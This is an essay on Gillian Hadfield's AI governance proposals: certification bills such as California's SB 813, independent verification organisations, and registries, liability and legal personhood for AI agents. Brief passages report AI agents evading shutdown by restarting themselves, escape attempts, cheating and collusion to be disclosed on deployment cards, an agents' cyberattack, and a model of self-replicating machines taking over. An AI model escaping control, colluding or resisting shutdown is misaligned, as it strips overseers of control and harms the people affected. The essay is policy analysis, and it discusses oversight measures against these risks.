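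*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee staff analysis of the bill's March 2025 version, however, warned that private certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Under that version, the attorney general would designate the certifiers but could not modify their plans, and the certifiers would audit their own independence.

The committee also reported Fathom's estimate that only a handful of organisations could qualify, including Fathom itself. When Labenz asked whether Fathom wanted to become a regulator, Freedman said it was giving small grants to technical groups for proofs of concept and had no financial interest in the outcome, but he didn't rule out applying. Hadfield accepted that there were too few qualified bodies. Non-profits that test models for the labs had told her they needed more resources, and she said the work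 was "a bigger job than a few very virtuous people can do". She therefore supported a voluntary bill, although her original model was compulsory. In her view, a government can't sensibly order companies to buy a service that hardly anyone sells, so it should first give them an incentive to buy it.

SB 813's incentive for certification was protection in lawsuits, which caused most of the bill's problems. In the March 2025 version, certification was a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would have no claim against the company or the developer. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the defence to a "rebuttable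 presumption", meaning a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care unless the injured person produced evidence to the contrary.

Hadfield defended that version. She told Labenz that "you can always sue", and that people can sue over a drug even after regulators have approved it. This is true of many drugs, but the US Supreme Court has held that federal law blocks many such claims over generic drugs and the riskiest medical devices. Her better argument was that a negligence case decides what a company should have done only after somebody has been hurt, and many victims can't afford to bring one, whereas a certifier would check before anyone was hurt.

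The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent plaintiffs, made the strong counterargument that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good independent standard. So a certificate from a strict regulator would help its holder without any new law, and one from a lax regulator shouldn't help at all. The presumption would add only certainty for developers, which was the incentive Fathom wanted to offer them.

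Labenz doubted that any of this would work for a catastrophe, because there is little point in suing a laboratory after a leak kills ten million people. Freedman agreed and wanted to amend the bill to exclude harms that large. Hadfield called regulatory markets "one tool in the toolbox" and said that countries don't rely on lawsuits to keep nuclear plants from blowing up. Labenz also described a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make companies liable for near misses. Hadfield thought it might be a fine amendment to the law, but she still wanted somebody to check beforehand for bioweapons risk and for trading agents that could set off the equivalent of a bank run.

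Labenz also raised a concern from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that only big companies could afford certification, leaving start-ups without the legal benefit. Hadfield answered that markets cater to different budgets, and that the current style of regulation, such as Europe's data protection law, is already too expensive for small firms. Her point about markets depends on regulators finding it worthwhile to serve small clients.

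His last alternative was to make AI companies buy insurance and let the insurers work out the risks. Hadfield said that insurers can price car accidents and building sites because they have decades of court cases and safety codes to go on, but not for AI. They also cover liability, so if the law doesn't hold a company responsible for a harm, its insurer has nothing to price. She also didn't think insurers should decide how much bioweapons risk a society accepts. Freedman suspected that an insurer might willingly cover the end of civilisation, since nobody would be left to claim. Hadfield would use insurance as a supplement, and pointed to Armilla, a start-up whose assessments help AI companies get cover through Lloyd's of London.

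Labenz replied that insurers would simply hire the experts she wants to license. The history of Underwriters Laboratories supports him, because insurance companies, the underwriters in its name, paid for its early testing. But electrical fires were common enough for insurers to learn from, whereas AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that.

### What California passed

SB 813 changed a great deal before it became law. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) indicate that legislators dropped the presumption when they replaced the attorney general with a new commission. By June 2026 the bill gave that commission seven members and the job of writing safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), that no seven people could know enough about health care,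 finance, cybersecurity and every other field. The legislature then dropped the commission as well.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law explicitly makes hiring one voluntary. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do.

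The liability benefit has therefore mostly gone. The law departs further from Hadfield's model by not telling the agency to set safety outcomes. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether they are competent and independent. Government-set outcomes were her answer to the democratic complaint, and without them the law is mainly a system for accrediting auditors. Hadfield had told Labenz that the bill would keep changing and that the important thing was to start, so she may still count the law as progress. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it the first of its kind in the nation. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors.

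Ohio's HB 628 is closer to the bill she defended on the podcast. It would license IVOs and create an advisory council in the attorney general's office, according to *H.B. 628* (Maisva, 2026), an analysis by the legislature's research staff. Hadfield and Freedman wrote in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* in May 2026 that it also includes the rebuttable presumption. Fathom testified for the bill in March (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 628*), but in May it was still in a House committee (Ohio Legislature, *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*).

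Virginia's governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The bill only orders a study of whether a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is feasible, with a report due by 1 November, according to the policy tracker PRIA. Connecticut went further in May and authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets the outcomes, as Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes. The Illinois legislature passed a compulsory scheme, SB 315, but its auditors would check whether large frontier developers comply with the law, which is a narrower job than Hadfield wants regulators to do.

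Demand remains a problem for all of these. In February 2026 Hadfield gave the keynote at a Fathom workshop on IVOs in Paris. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* doesn't quote the speech, but it reports that the market "has not yet materialized at scale", with too few buyers and hesitant investors.

### Compulsory again, for the worst risks

Hadfield's writing in 2026 put more weight on what only governments can do. In May she and Freedman listed setting universal minimum standards, deciding who is liable, and licensing the overseers. They repeated that insurers can't price AI risk until the law establishes who is responsible. They also warned that voluntary self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by looking like accountability. Voluntary certification under a state law differs somewhat from self-regulation, but it could easily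 have the same effect.

In June 2026 she went further in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The federal government had just ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch, and she complained that there was no neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell. She accepted voluntary schemes for unreliable business agents, or for chatbots that might steer a teenager towards self-harm. But catastrophic risks, she wrote, "are too consequential to leave optional". She also wrote that she and her "colleagues at Fathom" came up with the IVO model a decade ago, which can't be right, because Freedman had told Labenz in 2025 that Fathom was just over a year old.

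The piece supports the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one. If an IVO found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its release. Hadfield describes this as an independent crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a lab kept its word. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, IVOs would check compliance with the act and assess each developer's safety framework and risk monitoring, which sounds more like an audit.

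The federal draft makes regulation compulsory again, as in Hadfield's 2019 model, but it may not keep the competition between regulators. Fathom now says that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification more naturally than compulsory verification, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. Only a few companies build frontier models, so there might not be enough business for several regulators. If there were only one, the government could hardly threaten to revoke its licence, and developers would have no other regulator to switch to.

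## Talks and interviews on AI agents in the economy

An independent verification organization would check a model or the company that built it. Hadfield separately worries about what happens when people send AI agents out to buy, sell and sign contracts. Market rules assume that anyone doing these things is an identifiable person or firm, and an AI agent is neither.

In August 2023 Hadfield gave the presidential address to the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, titled "Institutions, Organizations and Transformative AI". Her curriculum vitae lists the title but not the content. In October 2024 she wrote about AI agents in the *Fortune* magazine article *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024). She said she lies awake worrying about large numbers of agents joining the economy with "essentially zero legal infrastructure in place". Workers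 and companies have to identify themselves before joining the economy, but an agent can start trading without doing so.

### The $100,000 agent

Her main example is a test for AI proposed in 2023 by Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft later hired to run its AI division. The test is to give an agent $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Hadfield is interested in what the agent would have to do to get there. It would control a bank account, sign contracts, build a shop and acquire a commercial reputation, and it might hire people or copy itself.

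Suppose Maria gives an agent the money and the instruction. The agent opens an online shop and orders 4,000 lamps from a supplier at $15 each, payable on delivery. Then it finds a cheaper lamp and cancels the $60,000 order. The supplier sells the lamps elsewhere for $35,000 and is $25,000 worse off.

At present the supplier may have only the shop's name and an email address. A determined lawyer could perhaps trace Maria, but Hadfield points out that people enforce their rights less often when doing so costs more, so owners have less reason to make sure their agents act honestly.

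At a minimum, Hadfield proposes a register that gives an identity to every agent that trades online. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its identity, as employers already check workers and banks check companies. The law could also require each agent to have a named person or firm responsible for what it does. The supplier would then look up Maria and sue her for $25,000. She might say she had never heard of the lamps. But courts normally hold people to deals within the authority they gave their agent, or appeared to give it, and "make a million dollars" surely covers buying stock. Maria would probably lose, and she would owe the money even if the agent had already lost the whole $100,000.

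Hadfield expects courts to struggle with this, because they rarely hold people responsible for things they couldn't have foreseen. Her point applies better to accidents than to contracts, since someone who breaks a contract generally has to pay even if they weren't at fault. But if the agent had knocked a rival's website offline to win customers, Maria could argue that nobody expects a shopkeeping program to do that, and a court might agree. Hadfield wants legislators to write clear rules for such cases.

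More radically, she also suggests letting the supplier sue the agent itself. The agent would have legal personhood, meaning it could sue, be sued and own assets, which doesn't depend on consciousness or moral status. The supplier could ask a court to seize money from the agent's account without having to find Maria. If the agent had $40,000 left, the supplier would recover the full $25,000. If it had only $9,000, the supplier would lose the other $16,000 and couldn't recover it from Maria's own savings. Because personhood makes it easier to sue but can make it harder to collect, Hadfield would require agents to hold enough assets to pay damages.

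### Switching an agent off by law

Hadfield made the argument to a live audience in Washington in *AI Ethics and Safety* (2025), a January episode of the podcast On with Kara Swisher. The other guests were Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, and the computer scientist Mark Dredze. Hadfield said she didn't know whether agents would become competent enough to do all this, but that companies were spending billions on it. She compared her register to the permit a hot dog stand needs.

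She also told Swisher that no law yet makes whoever sends out an agent responsible for it, which is too strong. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But that passenger knew which airline to sue, and Hadfield's complaint is much stronger where there is no known company behind the agent.

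In this interview, Hadfield added the idea of using liability as an off switch. If the law requires "assets attached to that agent", a court can take them, and regulators can bar a harmful agent from doing business. Swisher objected that the agents would turn themselves back on. Hadfield replied that they would still have to give up their assets. Swisher questioned whether they would, and soon changed the subject.

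Her doubt was reasonable, because the answer depends on who holds the money. A bank will freeze an account if a court orders it to, but nobody can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet if only the agent has the key. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal by other researchers, recommends a similar arrangement. Agents would have their own wallets and identities "independent of any human operator", and would earn trust through a record of their past performance on a blockchain. Maria's supplier could check that record before shipping the lamps, but would have no person to sue afterwards and possibly no assets that a court could reach.

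### When software does the shopping

Hadfield presented "An Economy of AI Agents" at a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) workshop at Stanford in September 2025 and at the Federal Reserve Board in December. The accompanying chapter, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), written with the MIT economist Andrew Koh, mostly surveys open questions. Hadfield and Koh also ask what happens to prices when agents shop for people whose wishes they know imperfectly, an economic problem that would exist even if every agent obeyed the law.

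Nobody can tell an agent everything they want, for the same reason nobody can write a complete contract. So agents will make mistakes, and some buyers will get the wrong goods. Hadfield and Koh argue that these mistakes can also distort prices for everyone, unless two conditions hold: the market is large enough that no single buyer affects the price, and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero.

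Suppose 10,000 households each want 10 kilograms of coffee a year, and each household's agent is independently as likely to buy 9 kilograms as 11. Every household gets the wrong amount, but the errors nearly cancel out. Total demand will usually be within 200 kilograms of the correct 100,000, so the price barely moves. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, which has a slight bias towards buying coffee, and they all buy 11. Demand is 10% too high, so the price rises, people who do their own shopping pay more, and farmers plant coffee that nobody wanted. Economists usually trust prices as a signal to producers of what people want, but here the price is misleading.

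Errors could easily coincide like this if a few companies supply most of the agents, or if a seller learns how to manipulate a popular one. Hadfield and Koh cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. But the chapter also cites a model by Koh and a co-author in which distorted choices push prices down far enough to leave consumers better off overall.

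The September version of the chapter had a much bleaker example that the shorter December version leaves out. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart from good ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity goes into making more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is deliberately stark, but the disaster depends on buyers' inability to tell the machines apart, which gives some support to identification and testing.

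Hadfield and Koh also point out that legal identity for humans is an invention. The Qin state in China imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to help collect taxes, and ancient Athenians had to register as citizens before they could own land or use the courts. This history is also a warning, because the Qin used surnames for conscription and forced labour.

### The August 2026 workshop

On 8 and 9 August 2026 Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, brought together 25 people from universities, AI labs, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies to work on these problems. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) published the resulting proposals later that month. Dan Hendrycks directs the centre and Leo Wu works there, so the article may not give Hadfield's view on every point.

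The most detailed proposal is for agent IDs. An agent's owner would register it with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier that works like a licence plate. Businesses could see that somebody is responsible for the agent without learning who, and could ask the registry to trace that person if necessary. A separate profile would list the model behind the agent, the tests it has been through, whom it acts for and what it may do. Before making 4,000 lamps, the supplier could have checked whether Maria's agent had permission to spend $60,000.

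One objection is that criminals won't register their agents. In 2024 Hadfield's answer was to require everyone else to check registration, so that an unregistered agent would have trouble finding anyone to trade with. The workshop's design makes checking optional, which lets the scheme start without new legislation but makes her answer much weaker. Checks also don't stop an agent that breaks in instead of trading, because an intruder has no reason to identify itself. The article's example is a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Investigators eventually traced the attack to OpenAI.

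Another objection is that an agent may not remain a single entity, since it can split, copy itself or merge with another, and may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Hadfield replied in *Fortune* that the law often draws artificial boundaries, for example by requiring a company to dissolve formally before it can disappear. That is fair, but companies rarely create 500 subsidiaries that last only an afternoon. It might be simpler to register the owner and require every copy to link back to them.

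Privacy is harder to reconcile with accountability. If the identifiers resemble the "pairwise" ones that some websites use, each business will see a different one, so businesses can't combine their information about an agent. But Hadfield and Koh want bad behaviour to affect an agent's future trade, so its profile would have to include a record of the cancelled lamps that other suppliers could see. They also warn that agents might falsify their records, and question whether one accidental breach should lead to a permanent blacklist.

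The workshop also proposed "model deployment cards", which AI companies might publish every quarter. Existing model cards mostly report tests done before release, while these would report what happened afterwards, including misuse by customers, attempts by agents to escape, cheating, and collusion between agents inside the company. Hadfield and colleagues hope that once one developer publishes a card, others will feel pressure to follow. But a company that looks hard for escape attempts will report more of them than one that barely looks, so readers would need to know how each company searched. The article's suggestion to give auditors access to more of the data would help with this.

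The last proposal was to limit agents' access to money, so that a rogue agent can't quickly build up a fortune. Banks could restrict the kinds of payment agents make and freeze the accounts of agents known to be dangerous. According to the article, though, strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency, where payments are hard to reverse and identity checks are rare. The article suggests that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. This would probably help with ordinary mistakes, but a criminal would give that instruction, and anyone who downloads an open model can train it not to refuse.

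### Should an agent be a legal person?

Hadfield answers people who find it odd to sue software by pointing out that corporations are artificial too. The law lets a corporation own assets and appear in court under its own name, so nobody has to track down its shareholders. Hadfield wrote in *Fortune* that a separate legal status for agents is "probably something we'd have to do" in a world with more agents than people.

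The analogy between corporations and AI agents works for names and assets but less well for behaviour. A corporation acts through people, who fear prison, dismissal and disgrace. A fine would change what an agent does only if its training had made it avoid losing money, or if the fine led the owner who put up the money to control the agent better.

Governments have started to consider the idea. According to Hadfield and colleagues, by late August 2026 the Argentine Congress was considering a proposal from President Javier Milei for companies that humans own but only agents run, and Delaware had introduced a similar one in July. In the article, they are more cautious about personhood than Hadfield was in 2024. They write that personhood might reassure businesses that won't deal with an agent they can't sue, but that existing law may provide enough accountability and owners could use agents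 to escape liability.

The case against legal personhood for AI agents seems stronger for now. Maria could already put her $100,000 into a limited company and let the agent run the shop. The supplier would sue the company, which would have human directors with legal duties. Personhood would add something mainly when no human was willing or able to be in charge, which is also when the risks are greatest. Hadfield's requirement that agents hold assets addresses the problem of empty accounts well, but legislators would have to decide how much an unpredictable agent needs to hold.

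An agent's rights might also grow once the law recognised it as a person. The August article describes personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and duties, so a government could let agents own property and be sued without giving them any other rights. But American corporations gained free speech rights largely through the courts, so legislators may not be able to keep agents' rights that limited.

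Hadfield's work with Koh also gives a reason to worry about corporate power. Companies stop growing partly because people communicate slowly and don't much like working, and agents may have neither problem. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which, as organisational costs fall, the economy suddenly switches from many specialised firms to a few giants operating across many industries. If each agent were also a separate legal person, such a giant could divide its liabilities among a million agents.

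### Did her subject change after 2023?

The talks listed in Hadfield's curriculum vitae suggest that AI agents became a more prominent subject only after 2023, and that she continued to speak on her other subjects.

| Date | Title | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2018 | Norms in Multi-Agent Systems | DeepMind safety meetup |
| November 2019 | Modeling Multiagent Normative Systems | OpenAI |
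| June 2022 | Letting AI In (and keeping them out of) the Club | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| January 2025 | The Future of Economics and Agentic AI | American Economic Association |
| September 2025 | An Economy of AI Agents | NBER workshop |
| April 2026 | Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance | University of Pennsylvania |

Agents appear early in the listed titles. In AI research, though, a multi-agent system can be any group of interacting programs, and the 2018 and 2019 titles are about norms, as in her simulations of berry pickers. The 2022 title already describes AI systems as possible members of a human group. The first listed title to combine agents and economics is from January 2025, three months after the *Fortune* article. AI companies were starting to sell agents around then, so she may have been responding to the industry as much as changing her mind. She had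 also raised the problem on television in May 2023.

Hadfield also continued to speak about regulation, her older subject. Of thirteen entries for talks and panels between February and June 2026, six have regulatory markets or verification in their titles, and only one has AI agents. The list is a selection, and titles are a crude measure of what she discussed. That May she also talked about AI and the economy for a general audience on Sinead Bovell's podcast *I've Got Questions*. The episode's title includes the phrase "the biggest change AI could bring to the economy", but not what that change is. In her 2026 article for the journal *PNAS*, Hadfield treats registering agents and creating regulatory markets as parts of the same task, which is to build the legal machinery that produces and applies rules.
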